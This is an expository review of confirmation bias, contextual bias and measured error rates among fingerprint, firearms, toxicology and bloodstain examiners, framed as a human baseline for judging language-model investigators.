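# Confirmation bias and error rates in human investigators as a baseline for language models

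## Measuring whether an investigator has been misled

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, collected examples from laboratories and practical life, including witch trials and mistaken medical diagnoses. The bias matters a lot in jobs that require judgments based on evidence that may be irrelevant, incomplete or faked. Forensic examiners decide whether two fingerprints match, intelligence analysts judge what a foreign government is about to do, and security analysts decide whether a strange event on a computer network is an attack.

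A language-model investigator is a text-generating program that reads evidence of this kind, often fetching it with search tools, and returns a verdict on what happened. Its failure rate is not very informative on its own, because the people who now do the work fail too. Their measured performance on a stated task, called the human baseline, is the standard for judging whether a model would do that task better or worse.

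Investigators cannot simply report whether something has misled them, so the measurement has to come from outside. The United Kingdom's Forensic Science Regulator, in *Cognitive Bias Effects Relevant to Forensic Science Examinations* (2020), warns that the bias is subconscious, so people are unlikely to know whether it has affected them. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013), in *The forensic confirmation bias*, describe an experiment in which fingerprint examiners who believed they were working on a murder said more often that the context had influenced them than those who believed they were working on a forgery, yet the type of case had no overall effect on their conclusions.

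### Confirmation bias and contextual bias in one case

Suppose a company's customer database was copied at two in the morning, and the server's log is the main evidence. The log fits a theft by a departing employee, and it fits an automatic backup nearly as well. Before the analyst opens the log, a manager mentions that the employee received a warning for lateness last year. If the analyst concludes that the copy was a theft, but without the remark would have concluded that it was a backup, she has shown contextual bias, which is a change in a judgment of evidence caused by information that has no bearing on that evidence.

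Now suppose the manager says nothing, and the analyst reasonably comes to suspect the employee from the log alone. She searches his e-mail for signs of a grudge, finds one sour message, and never checks whether the backup ran that night. This is confirmation bias, because her error is in how she tests a belief she already holds. Unlike in the earlier case, no irrelevant information has reached her.

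Contextual bias and confirmation bias combine easily, since a stray remark can create the suspicion that then steers the search, and authors distinguish them differently. The Regulator lists them separately. Curley, Munro and colleagues, in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, treat confirmation bias as one form of contextual bias, while Kassin and colleagues use "forensic confirmation bias" for all the effects that beliefs, motives and circumstances have on evidence. Separating the two is useful for measurement because an experimenter can add or remove a remark and compare the verdicts, but to detect a one-sided search she must also record what the investigator looked for.

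There is a formal test for whether context has "no bearing" on evidence. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, writes E for the evidence, H for the hypothesis under examination, A for its alternative, and (here shortened) C for the context. The context is irrelevant to the task when

p(E | H) = p(E | H, C) and p(E | A) = p(E | A, C).

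In words, learning C does not change how probable the evidence would be under either H or A. A backup leaves the same log whether or not the employee was often late, so the warning is irrelevant. News that the IT department had just moved the backup to two in the morning is relevant, and the analyst should use it, because it makes the log much more probable under the innocent explanation. Context can be irrelevant in this sense and still bear on guilt. A confession, for example, makes guilt more probable but does not change how similar two fingerprints should look if the suspect left both.

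### Error, influence and inconsistency

It is easy to run together three quantities that need three different experiments.

One measure is the plain error rate, which is how often an investigator is wrong on ordinary evidence. To measure it, experimenters must know the correct answer (the ground truth) and participants must not. Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024), in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, point out that nobody knows the correct answers in real casework for certain, so researchers have to create test material whose source they have controlled. The published error rates of fingerprint examiners come from such tests.

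Another is influence, or how far a misleading cue moves the answer:

influence = share of accusing verdicts with the cue − share of accusing verdicts without it, on the same evidence.

The subtraction requires a control group. If 60% of analysts who heard about the lateness accuse the employee, we can't tell how much hearing about it influenced them until we know whether 20% or 58% of analysts who heard nothing would also have accused him. Curley and colleagues criticize a well-known 2006 experiment for lacking a control group. In that experiment, four of five fingerprint experts abandoned their own earlier matches after hearing a misleading story about the prints.

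Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 paid volunteers to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, on a seven-point scale of certainty. A control group saw only the photographs. The other groups also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the experimenters attributed to a human reviewer or to a computer. Within each labelled group, half of the volunteers saw a given pair with one label and the rest saw it with the opposite label, so that the difficulty of particular faces would not be mistaken for an effect of the labels.

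The remaining quantity is inconsistency, which is how much answers vary when the information given stays the same. Researchers distinguish repeatability (whether the same person reaches the same conclusion twice) from reproducibility (whether different people reach the same conclusion). A repeat test measures repeatability by showing people the same evidence again, with no new information, after enough time for them to forget it.

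Without that test, an experimenter may mistake ordinary variation in judgments for influence. Kassin and colleagues report a study in which six Dutch firearms examiners judged six pairs of bullets twice, months apart, once with a suggestive case description and once without. Ten of the 36 judgments changed. Attributing every change to the description would imply that it misled the examiners more than a quarter of the time, but the description had no significant effect, and Kassin and colleagues interpreted the changes as a reliability problem. The null result is weak evidence that such descriptions have no influence, because there were only six examiners and, as far as Kassin and colleagues could tell, nobody had checked that the description created any expectation of guilt.

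An investigator can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, one who accuses everybody reaches the same verdict every time, whatever the cues, but is wrong about every innocent person.

### Irrelevant context, missing evidence and planted evidence

The inputs that mislead investigators also differ, and they call for different responses. The manager's remark about lateness is irrelevant context, so the analyst should ignore it. If it changes her reading of the log, she has made an error of method, even if her verdict is correct.

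Missing evidence can also mislead an investigator. Suppose the entries showing whether the backup ran are absent, either because the company never kept them or because a thief deleted them. Intelligence analysts use the term "denial" for the second case, where an adversary deliberately hides true information. An investigator can reason faultlessly from what remains and still be wrong, so scoring her on the verdict alone would be unfair. A fairer measure is whether she notices the gap and claims less certainty. An experimenter can test this by withholding an item from half of the participants and comparing the two groups' confidence.

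Finally, the thief may have logged in with the departing employee's password so that the employee's name would stand in the log. That is planted evidence, false material that an adversary leaves for an investigator to find, and the supplying of false information goes by the name of deception. A login under the employee's name passes Thompson's test of relevance, since it is more probable if he was the thief than if he was not. An analyst who moves towards him is responding to evidence, as she should. Her mistake, if she makes one, is to give too little weight to the possibility that somebody else produced it. (Planted evidence in this sense contains claims or traces and no instructions. Text that orders a language model to do something is a different attack.)

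A remedy for one way of being misled may do nothing for another. The Regulator's most powerful safeguard against contextual bias is to show examiners only the information their analysis requires. This would keep the remark about lateness from the analyst, but she would still receive the forged login.

### A hundred cases

Suppose that an analyst judges 100 cases of which 20 are real attacks and 80 are harmless. The prevalence, the share of all cases that are real attacks, is 20%. Working without any cue, she declares an attack in 20 cases and is right in 16 of them. The other four are false positives, declarations of an attack where there is none. She also clears four real attacks, and these are misses. The usual rates follow:

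- false-positive rate = false positives ÷ harmless cases = 4 ÷ 80 = 5%
- miss rate = misses ÷ real attacks = 4 ÷ 20 = 20%
- precision = correct declarations ÷ all declarations = 16 ÷ 20 = 80%

A false positive is an error by the investigator, while a false alarm is an alert that a security tool raises on harmless activity. An analyst who dismisses a false alarm has made no mistake. Some authors, including Robson and colleagues, also use "false alarm" for the human error.

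Precision changes with the prevalence of attacks even when an investigator's error rates stay the same. Suppose an analyst catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases. In 100 cases with 20 attacks, she catches 16 and raises 4 false positives, so her precision is 80%. In 1,000 cases with 20 attacks, she still catches 16 but raises 49 false positives, and her precision falls to about 25%. The percentage of correct verdicts is an even worse measure, because someone who cleared every case without reading it would score 80% on the first set and 98% on the second.

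Measuring only one of the two error rates is also not enough. Robson and colleagues gave very difficult fingerprint pairs to 44 experts and 44 novices, under time limits and without the usual tools. The experts recognised 77% of the true matches and the novices 70%, a modest gap. But the novices declared a match on 52% of the pairs from different fingers, compared with 12% for the experts.

### A moved threshold and poorer discrimination

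Signal detection theory, which began with problems such as reading radar screens, explains how the two errors trade against each other. The investigator forms an impression of how suspicious each case looks. Attacks look more suspicious on average than harmless events, but the two groups overlap, so she needs a decision threshold, an amount of evidence above which she declares an attack. Lowering it catches more attacks and accuses more innocent people. Her ability to tell the groups apart, or discrimination, is a separate matter, and the commonest measure of it is

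d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate),

where the hit rate is the share of real attacks she catches and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. If the impressions in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, d′ stays the same wherever she puts the threshold.

The table gives the analyst's results on the 100 cases with no cue and after each of three cues. The figures are invented, but the d′ values are calculated from them.

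| Condition | Attacks caught (of 20) | Misses | False positives (of 80) | Precision | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 16 | 4 | 4 | 80% | 2.5 |
| Cue pointing to guilt | 18 | 2 | 9 | 67% | 2.5 |
| Cue pointing to innocence | 12 | 8 | 1 | 92% | 2.5 |
| Cue that confuses | 14 | 6 | 9 | 61% | 1.7 |

The cue pointing to guilt more than doubles the analyst's false positives because she has become more willing to accuse, but she distinguishes attacks from harmless events exactly as well as before. After the confusing cue, she makes more misses and more false positives. Moving her threshold for accusing can't increase both, so her ability to distinguish attacks from harmless events has worsened.

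Experiments have found both shifts in threshold and losses of discrimination. Howard and colleagues found that labels on face pairs did not change volunteers' discrimination, although two earlier researchers had suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces, which should lower it. The labels did change the threshold, enough to shift ratings by a full step on a seven-point scale, whether the label supposedly came from a human or a computer. Searston, Tangen and Eva, in *Putting Bias Into Context* (2015), found that stories of more severe crimes made people say "match" more often with little effect on their ability to tell matching prints from non-matching ones. In their second experiment, the case information resembled an earlier case that had ended in a match, and accuracy fell. The effect therefore depends on the kind of cue, and the number of changed verdicts alone doesn't show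 whether the threshold or discrimination changed.

A cue that shifts an investigator's threshold but leaves discrimination intact can raise or lower the number of correct verdicts, depending on the proportion of guilty cases. Curley and colleagues argue that bias is not the same as error, and that context favouring the prosecution may produce more correct decisions where most samples are true matches. The arithmetic partly supports this. With 20 attacks in 100 cases, the cue pointing to guilt lowers the analyst's correct verdicts from 92 to 89. With 80 attacks in 100 cases, the same cue raises them from 83 to about 90.

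Thompson's reply concerns the verdict's value as evidence. The likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-positive rate, is how many times more probable a declaration of attack is for a real attack than for a harmless case. In the table it is 16 without a cue and 8 after the cue pointing to guilt. Thompson fitted a signal detection model to a large black-box study of fingerprint examiners, which scored their conclusions on items with known answers and ignored their reasoning, and got a ratio of about 500. Lowering the threshold by about a quarter of a standard deviation cut the ratio to about 250, and lowering it by one standard deviation cut the ratio to about 39.

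He then placed the examiner in a deliberately simple model of a court, where the verdict depends on one eyewitness and one forensic comparison, and convicting an innocent person counts ten times as heavily as acquitting a guilty one. The strictest threshold gave the best overall score when 10% of suspects were guilty, and the loosest did when 90% were. But with the loosest threshold, the court convicted 8.1% of innocent suspects whatever share of suspects were guilty, compared with 0.6% with the strictest.

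Thompson also doubts that examiners could choose well between thresholds, because they know the rest of the case only as police and prosecutors describe it. A jury that hears a confession and then a fingerprint match, without knowing that the confession helped produce the match, counts the confession twice. This objection seems right when someone else will combine the investigator's verdict with other evidence. It is weaker when the verdict is final and the context is reliable, as Curley and colleagues' argument requires.

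Published error rates are also of limited use because they depend on the examiners' thresholds. Thompson notes that examiners may set their thresholds differently in casework than in a test, possibly without knowing it, so error rates measured in a test need not hold in casework. For this reason, the American Association for the Advancement of Science recommended that laboratories mix samples of known origin into routine work, so that examiners would not know they were being studied. Thresholds also matter when comparing a model's error rate with a human one. A model with fewer misses than the analysts may simply be readier to accuse, and we can only tell by checking its false-positive rate on the same cases.

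## Fingerprint examiners tested without case information

Police had used fingerprints as evidence for more than a hundred years before anyone ran a large test of examiners' accuracy. After the FBI Laboratory misidentified a print in the 2004 Madrid bombing investigation, its review committee recommended such a test. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports the test, which the team carried out for the FBI and Noblis, a non-profit research organisation. Later tests of other examiners copied much of its design. The examiners saw pairs of images and learned nothing about a suspect or a crime, so the results measure how often examiners make errors when nobody is trying to mislead them.

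### Building the test

A latent print is an impression that a finger leaves by accident, and it is often smudged or partial. An examiner compares it with an exemplar, a cleaner impression that police take from a known person with ink or a scanner. She first decides whether the latent print has enough detail to compare. If it doesn't, she records it as having no value. Otherwise, she compares the two and answers identification (the same finger), exclusion (different fingers) or inconclusive.

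Ulery and colleagues collected prints from 165 fingers belonging to 21 people so that they could be sure which finger each print came from. Fingerprint specialists selected latent prints of widely varying quality, including some poor ones. The team combined 356 latent prints and 484 exemplars into 744 pairs, and in 520 of these both prints came from the same finger.

For the other 224 pairs, the team searched the FBI's fingerprint database, which held the prints of more than 58 million people, and chose difficult look-alikes from the results, because prints that look nothing alike would have made the test too easy. Wrong candidates often reach examiners the same way in real work, since the search software only lists similar prints and a person makes the decision.

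The team then recruited 169 practising examiners, mostly volunteers, with a median of ten years' experience. Each received about 100 randomly assigned pairs, on average 69 matching and 33 non-matching, and had several weeks to judge them. The software showed the pairs in a fixed order and did not let examiners return to earlier answers. As in any black-box study, the researchers scored only the conclusions.

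Examiners compared non-matching pairs 4,083 times after judging the latent print good enough for an identification. They made six false positives, a rate of 0.15% (rounded to 0.1% by Ulery and colleagues). They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the matching pairs they compared. Five examiners made the six false positives, whereas 85% wrongly excluded at least one matching pair. Yet 65% of participants had said they knew of no wrong exclusion they had made since their training.

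No two examiners made the same false positive, so a second examiner working independently would probably have caught all six. Wrong exclusions were concentrated on particular pairs. In one pair, a twisting finger had distorted the pattern, and 13 of 29 examiners wrongly excluded it. Another pair had a badly distorted exemplar, and 15 of 18 examiners wrongly excluded it. Ulery and colleagues report that nobody identified either pair correctly. They estimate that two independent examiners would both wrongly exclude a matching pair 0.85% of the time. However, many laboratories do not have a second examiner check exclusions, partly because there are so many.

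The 0.1% rate is the share of non-matching pairs that examiners wrongly identified as matches. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, explains it as one mistake in every 1,000 identifications, but the share of identifications that are wrong also depends on the proportion of pairs that match. That share was about 0.2% in this test, where most pairs matched and examiners identified roughly 61% of the matching pairs they compared. If only one pair in twenty had matched, the same two rates would have made between 4% and 5% of their identifications wrong. This calculation is pessimistic for ordinary casework because it assumes that every non-matching pair is as close a look-alike as those in the test.

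### The same examiners seven months later

In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 72 of the examiners 25 pairs each that they had judged about seven months earlier. Nobody told the examiners that they had seen the pairs before, and they didn't know how they had scored the first time.

The examiners repeated 236 of the 265 correct identifications that the researchers retested (89.1%), changing 20 to inconclusive and 9 to exclusions of the right finger. They repeated 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changes overall were to inconclusive. They did not repeat any of the four false positives that the researchers could retest, and they made no new ones in 645 other judgments of non-matching pairs. They repeated 68 of 226 misses (30%), whereas a different examiner would have made the same miss about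 19% of the time, so having a different examiner check a comparison catches more misses than having the same examiner repeat it.

Examiners were much less consistent on pairs they rated difficult. When they had rated a comparison obvious, easy or medium, they repeated 92% of their identifications, and other examiners reached the same conclusion 85% of the time. For difficult pairs, these figures fell to 69% and 55%.

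The passage of time explains little of this inconsistency. When examiners saw the same latent print twice within the first test, usually about a week apart, they agreed with themselves 92.2% of the time on whether it was good enough for an identification. After seven months, they agreed 89.7% of the time. Ulery and colleagues think much of the inconsistency comes from sorting a continuous quantity, the amount of usable detail, into a few categories, so an examiner can put the same borderline pair in different categories on different days.

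Examiners also differ in how much evidence they require for a definite conclusion. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attributed disagreements partly to the images and partly to examiners' unstated decision thresholds. In the 2011 test, one examiner reached a definite conclusion on 7% of non-matching pairs and another on 96%, although small samples exaggerate the spread.

The 72 examiners who took the retest were not quite typical of the original group. They had missed 8.8% of matching pairs in the first test, compared with 6.4% for those who were not retested.

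### Database searches, palms and bullets

In *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints*, Kellman, Mnookin and colleagues (2014) warned that false positives might become more common as databases grow, because searching more prints is more likely to return a close look-alike from the wrong person. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) tested this with prints from the FBI's current database. It is larger than the database used for the 2011 study, and searches of it return closer look-alikes.

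Hicklin and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 156 examiners 80 non-matching and 20 matching pairs of fingerprints. The examiners did not know the proportion, according to *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026). False positives made up 0.2% of responses to non-matching pairs, and misses made up 4.2% of responses to matching pairs. One examiner made most of the false positives, so the rate would have been much lower without that person. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that false positives had increased, and suggest that safeguards some agencies have adopted for database searches may be working.

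*On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (Quigley-McBride and Blackall, 2025) quotes miss rates of 7.5% for 2011 and 4.2% for 2025, but the two figures have different denominators. The 2025 denominator includes responses in which the examiner judged the latent print to have no value and never made a comparison. Excluding those responses raises the 2025 rate to 5.0%, which removes about a quarter of the apparent improvement.

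Examiners can do far worse when prints from different fingers look very similar. Koehler and Liu tested 135 agencies in China on two such pairs, and on one of them 15.9% of the answers were false positives. The rate for the other is uncertain, because Bécue and Champod (2022), in *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019*, give 28.1% and Quigley-McBride and Blackall give 18.1%. These pairs were chosen to be deceptive, so they cannot provide an average for casework, but they show that the low rates elsewhere depend on the mix of pairs.

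Palm prints make up roughly 30% of comparison cases, according to an informal estimate repeated by the Forensic Technology Center of Excellence (2020). Eldridge, De Donno and Champod (2022), in *Testing the Accuracy and Reliability of Palmar Friction Ridge Comparisons*, tested 226 examiners on 526 pairs. According to *A Primer on Error Rates in Fingerprint Examination*, the examiners reached 7,620 definite conclusions, of which 1,785 concerned non-matching pairs. Twelve of those 1,785 were false positives, a rate of 0.7%. (Bécue and Champod's review gives the same rate but lists only 2 false identifications, which would be 0.1%.) The examiners also wrongly excluded matching palms 552 times, in 9.5% of their definite conclusions about matching pairs.

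Firearms examiners do similar work with the marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, collected 8,640 comparisons from 173 volunteers, half on bullets and half on cartridge cases. They deliberately made the task hard by using steel ammunition, which takes marks poorly, and guns made consecutively, which might leave similar marks. About a third of the sets were true matches. The false-positive rate was 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases, and the miss rates were 2.87% and 1.87%.

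### Counting "inconclusive"

The size of all these rates depends on what the researchers do with examiners who decline to commit themselves. Monson and colleagues publish enough detail to calculate the bullet rate in more than one way. Their examiners compared 2,842 sets in which the bullets came from different guns. They wrongly declared an identification in 20, correctly eliminated the gun in 961, and answered "inconclusive" in the remaining 1,861. If inconclusive answers stay in the denominator, as Monson and colleagues prefer, then

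false-positive rate = 20 ÷ (20 + 1,861 + 961) = 0.70%.

(Their headline figure of 0.656% comes from a statistical model that lets each examiner have a different error rate.) If the calculation covers only definite answers, then

false-positive rate = 20 ÷ (20 + 961) = 2.0%.

The rate nearly triples although the examiners did nothing differently. The table shows the rate under both treatments for each study, calculated from published counts and percentages. The ranges for palm prints cover every possible split of that study's 1,840 inconclusive answers between matching and non-matching pairs.

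| Study | False positives, inconclusives included | False positives, definite answers only | Misses, inconclusives included | Misses, definite answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, 2011 (Ulery and colleagues) | 0.15% | 0.2% | 7.5% | 11% |
| Fingerprints from database searches, 2025 (Hicklin and colleagues) | 0.2% | 0.3% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| Palms, 2022 (Eldridge and colleagues) | 0.3–0.7% | 0.7% | 7.2–9.5% | 9.5% |
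| Bullets, 2022 (Monson and colleagues) | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Cartridge cases, 2022 (Monson and colleagues) | 0.9% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 2.3% |

Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, object that nearly all black-box studies count an inconclusive answer as correct rather than as a form of "don't know". Under that scoring, an examiner can get a low error rate by answering "inconclusive" on every hard pair. In the palm study, when one examiner answered "inconclusive", another examiner reached a definite conclusion on the same pair 61% of the time, so poor images alone can't explain these answers.

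Inconclusive answers are also much more common for non-matches. Monson's examiners gave them for 65% of the non-matching bullet sets and only 20% of the matching ones. Monson and colleagues reply that it is harder to be sure that two similar objects differ than that they match. They add that the examiners did not have the gun and could not fire it again, and that 7% worked under laboratory policies against ruling out a gun on its fine marks alone.

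Their main defence is that an inconclusive answer makes no claim about where the bullet came from, so it cannot be a false claim. They also argue that an inconclusive answer is better than a guess when a false identification could do great harm, and that adding inconclusive answers to false positives would mix answers that incriminate someone with answers that don't. Critics have proposed letting a group of examiners decide which answers should have been definite, but a majority can be wrong. Monson and colleagues point out that in the palm study, the consensus was wrong in 36 of the 45 cases where one examiner made an identification and the consensus was exclusion.

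This is a good argument against counting inconclusive answers as errors, which would give the bullet examiners an absurd false-positive rate of 66%, but it does not show that inconclusive answers belong in the denominator. The 0.70% rate estimates how often an examiner who receives a non-matching bullet will declare a match. The 2.0% rate estimates how often she is wrong when she reaches a definite conclusion about such a bullet. A defendant facing a declared match would want to know how many declared matches are wrong. In this study, 20 of 1,096 were wrong, or 1.8%, and that percentage would change with the proportion of true matches among the comparisons.

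### Missing answers, volunteers and a few weak examiners

If an examiner receives ten non-matching pairs and answers only the six easy ones, her error rate doesn't cover the four hard ones. Khan and Carriquiry calculate that 44% of the examiners in the palm study contributed no answers to its false-positive rate, and that those who did contribute left 37% of their items unanswered.

Khan and Carriquiry's statistical models allow the chance that an answer is missing to depend on whether it would have been wrong. They report that under such models, an error rate published as 0.4% could be at least 8.4% if inconclusive answers count as correct, and over 28% if they count as missing. These figures depend on assumptions about answers that nobody gave, so they are not measured error rates. Khan and Carriquiry say that their models do not solve the problem and that researchers need to release more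 data about examiners and test items. The models do show that a low published rate is weak evidence when a third or more of the answers are missing.

The problem is smaller in some studies. Hicklin and colleagues received 14,224 of the 15,600 responses they had assigned in the 2025 study, so about 9% were missing, and they published the data. In the firearms study, 256 examiners expressed interest and 173 took part. Monson and colleagues report that some volunteers withdrew before examining any packets, once they realised how much work it would be. They can't have been avoiding hard items they hadn't seen, though they may still differ from those who stayed.

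Participants also know they are taking a test. Quigley-McBride and Blackall point out that this may make examiners more cautious about declaring a match, which would make false positives rarer than in casework. Ulery and colleagues say examiners should ideally not know, but think this is impractical across many agencies, especially those that work with physical evidence. Monson and colleagues add that the rules on human research required their participants' informed consent.

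A few laboratories have run blind tests anyway. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre based at Iowa State University, summarises tests in which examiners received prints of known origin as if they were casework. The examiners made no false positives. They found no match for 41% of the test prints although the right person was in the database. In two of those cases they missed the right person's print among the search results, and in the rest the search had not returned it. The low number of examiner errors is mildly reassuring about test awareness. The tests also show that an investigator's success can depend heavily on what a search tool returns, which an experiment with ready-made pairs cannot measure.

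Average error rates hide large differences between examiners. Ten of the 173 firearms examiners made all 20 of the false positives on bullets. Two of them made four each, one in 18 non-matching sets and the other in 22, while about 80% of examiners made no false positives or false negatives on bullets. Because the errors are clustered, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.31% to 1.42%, and Monson and colleagues warn that it does not set limits on any one examiner's rate. Most examiners will do better than the average and a few will do much worse, which is some defence of the profession, but a court usually can't tell which group a particular examiner belongs to.

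### Accuracy with nothing to mislead

These large studies all found false-positive rates below 1% by their own counting methods, with higher rates for misses. Ulery and colleagues attribute part of the difference to a professional culture in which examiners consider a false identification more serious than a miss. Quigley-McBride and Blackall accept that examiners can be very accurate when they are not rushed or tired and have not heard irrelevant information about the case.

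They argue that the rates still do not validate a method. Under the usual procedure, examiners analyse, compare and evaluate the prints, and then a colleague verifies the conclusion, but the procedure does not specify how many features justify an identification. The published rates therefore reflect a mixture of personal standards. The rates also leave out verification, so a laboratory that checks every conclusion blindly should do better than its examiners alone.

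Examiners in these studies received no confessions or detectives' opinions, so the results cannot show how much such information would change their conclusions. In the 2012 retest, examiners reversed or withdrew about one in ten of their definite conclusions on a second look, and about three in ten on pairs they had called difficult. This ordinary variation is the baseline for judging any effect of case information.

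## Forensic examiners given a suggestive case story

Itiel Dror, a cognitive scientist, and David Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory, tested whether examiners would stand by their own earlier conclusions after hearing a new story about the case. Charlton was certain they would and, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, urged Dror not to waste his time. Their two experiments, both published in 2006, became the standard evidence that case information sways forensic experts. In the second, the experts changed 17% of their earlier judgments, which is the figure people usually quote.

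In the first experiment, Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) gave five fingerprint experts each a pair of prints that the same expert had called a match in a real case about five years earlier. The researchers told them that the prints came from the FBI's mistaken identification in the Madrid bombing investigation, which implied that they did not match, but also told them to ignore this and look only at the prints. Three experts now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide and one still declared a match, according to the British Psychological Society. The experiment had no control group, and examiners in real cases are rarely told that the FBI has already misidentified the prints.

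### Six experts and 48 old judgments

The second experiment included the missing comparison and used more ordinary stories. *An Industrial Revolution for Fingerprint Science?* (Charlton, 2011) reports the method and every result. Six experts, each with at least five years' experience with latent prints, each received eight pairs of prints from their own past casework. They had judged four pairs to be matches and four to be exclusions, and half of each group were difficult. Two other experts confirmed that all the old judgments were correct. The heads of the experts' laboratories handed over the folders and said that the conclusions would go into an assessment project on problematic prints.

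Four of each expert's pairs came with no story. Two of the old matches came with a statement implying innocence, for example that the suspect was in police custody at the time of the crime. Two of the old exclusions came with a statement implying guilt, for example that the suspect had confessed. Both kinds of statement were irrelevant in Thompson's sense.

| Earlier judgment | Story | Trials | Judgments changed |
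|---|---|---|---|
| Match | None | 12 | 1 |
| Match | Alibi | 12 | 4 |
| Exclusion | None | 12 | 1 |
| Exclusion | Confession | 12 | 0 |

The 17% figure comes from the 24 trials with a story, in which the experts changed four judgments. In the 24 trials without one, they changed two, or 8%. The story's estimated effect is the difference, about 8 percentage points, so half of the 17% is the rate at which experts changed their judgments when they saw the same prints again without a story. If stories had no effect, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about one time in three. That calculation treats the 48 trials as independent, but they weren't, because one expert made three of the six changes. Without that expert, there were two changes in 20 trials with a story and one in 20 without.

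The FBI's later retest of 72 examiners gives a sense of how much change to expect with no story. At its repeat rates for easier and difficult identifications, a set of old matches that was half difficult would show changes in about 20% of cases. (The comparison is rough, because the FBI's examiners rated difficulty themselves, whereas outside experts rated it for Dror and Charlton.)

The direction of the changes also differs from the usual summary. All four changes with a story followed an alibi, and none followed a confession. The only change to a match, and so the only one that could have incriminated somebody, came on a difficult pair with no story. The experiment therefore offers no evidence that a confession makes an examiner see a match. It offers a little evidence that an alibi makes an examiner abandon one, since a difference as large as four changes in 12 trials against one in 12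 would arise by chance about one time in six. Examiners may have responded more to a reason not to call a match because they particularly dread false identifications.

Dror and Rosenthal (2008), in *Meta-Analytically Quantifying the Reliability and Biasability of Forensic Experts*, combined the two experiments. Busey and Dror (2011), in *Special Abilities and Vulnerabilities in Forensic Expertise*, report a total of 53 pairs and 11 experts, eight of whom contradicted themselves at least once. One of the eight did so only on a pair without a story, so a story misled at most seven. Busey and Dror defend the design because each expert acts as his own control, which removes differences between people. That is a strength, and covert testing on real casework is rare, but 53 judgments are too few to tell a modest influence from none.

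### Numbers, bloodstains and faces

In their experiments, Dror and Charlton treated the answer other experts had agreed on as correct. Later experimenters used tasks where they knew the answer without relying on expert agreement.

Hamnett and Dror, in *The effect of contextual information on decision-making in forensic toxicology*, chose a task with almost no room for judgment. A common drug screen turns the colour of a treated blood sample into a number, and in the version they used, a number below a cut-off meant that the sample might contain opiates and needed a second, more exact test. The 58 participants, third-year undergraduates in forensic science and forensic chemistry, all saw the same readings and the same cut-off of 0.63. Hamnett and Dror randomly assigned 26 of them to also see a line about each death, and the other 32 saw no such line.

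| Reading | Correct decision | Story | Wrong without story | Wrong with story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | Test further | Prescribed morphine after surgery | 6% | 15% |
| 0.11 | Test further | Prescribed codeine for a back injury | 12% | 15% |
| 1.84 | Negative | Baby given morphine in palliative care, parents suing | 6% | 19% |
| 0.67 | Negative | Known drug user found near a syringe | 9% | 30% |

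The error rate on a fifth sample, from a person with no prescriptions, rose from 12.5% to 19%. The most quoted result is the rise from 6% to 19%, which is the difference between two students getting it wrong in one group and five in the other. The sample behind that result had a reading of 1.84, nearly three times the cut-off, so those students misjudged an obvious negative. The website Forensic Resources wrongly attributes the rise to a sample close to the cut-off.

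On the borderline sample, at 0.67, wrong answers went from 9% to 30%. Without the story, 21% of students said they were unsure, which Hamnett and Dror consider a defensible answer so near the cut-off. With the story, only 11% did. The mention of a syringe seems to have led some students who would otherwise have been unsure to give a confident wrong answer.

Students still made more mistakes on the top two samples in the table, where the story agreed with the number. If a story only pushed people towards what it implied, errors on those samples should have fallen. Hamnett and Dror suggest that having more to read may have burdened the students. Both this burden and bias from the story probably contributed, since errors rose more where the story contradicted the number (13 and 21 points, compared with 9 and 3), but with groups this small that difference is uncertain.

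In a second experiment, 53 students from the same class chose which drug tests to order after a death. The circumstances of the death were identical, but students told that the person was old tended to order tests for medicines, while those told that the person was young tended to order tests for drugs of abuse. Neither choice was wrong, but the result matters because the students' expectations determined what evidence would exist. Hamnett and Dror point out that if a laboratory tests only one group for a drug, its staff will come to believe that only that group uses it.

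Bloodstain analysts infer how blood got somewhere from the shape and spread of the stains. Taylor and colleagues (2016) made more than 400 spatter patterns on hard surfaces, so they knew the cause of each one, and gave them to experienced analysts with a short case summary. The summary was neutral, suggested the correct cause or suggested a wrong one. The analysts misclassified about 13% of the patterns, and they made more errors when the summary suggested a wrong cause. This is stronger evidence than the fingerprint experiments because the study tested working professionals on patterns with known causes and included a neutral condition.

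Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested a newer kind of investigative work, in which police software compares a face from a surveillance camera with a database and returns a list of possible matches, from which a person chooses. The experimenters showed 149 online volunteers a robber's face and three candidates, all innocent as far as the experimenters knew. One candidate had supposedly committed similar crimes, one had been in prison when the robbery took place, and one had served in the Coast Guard. The experimenters assigned these biographies at random, so each face was paired with each one about equally often across the volunteers.

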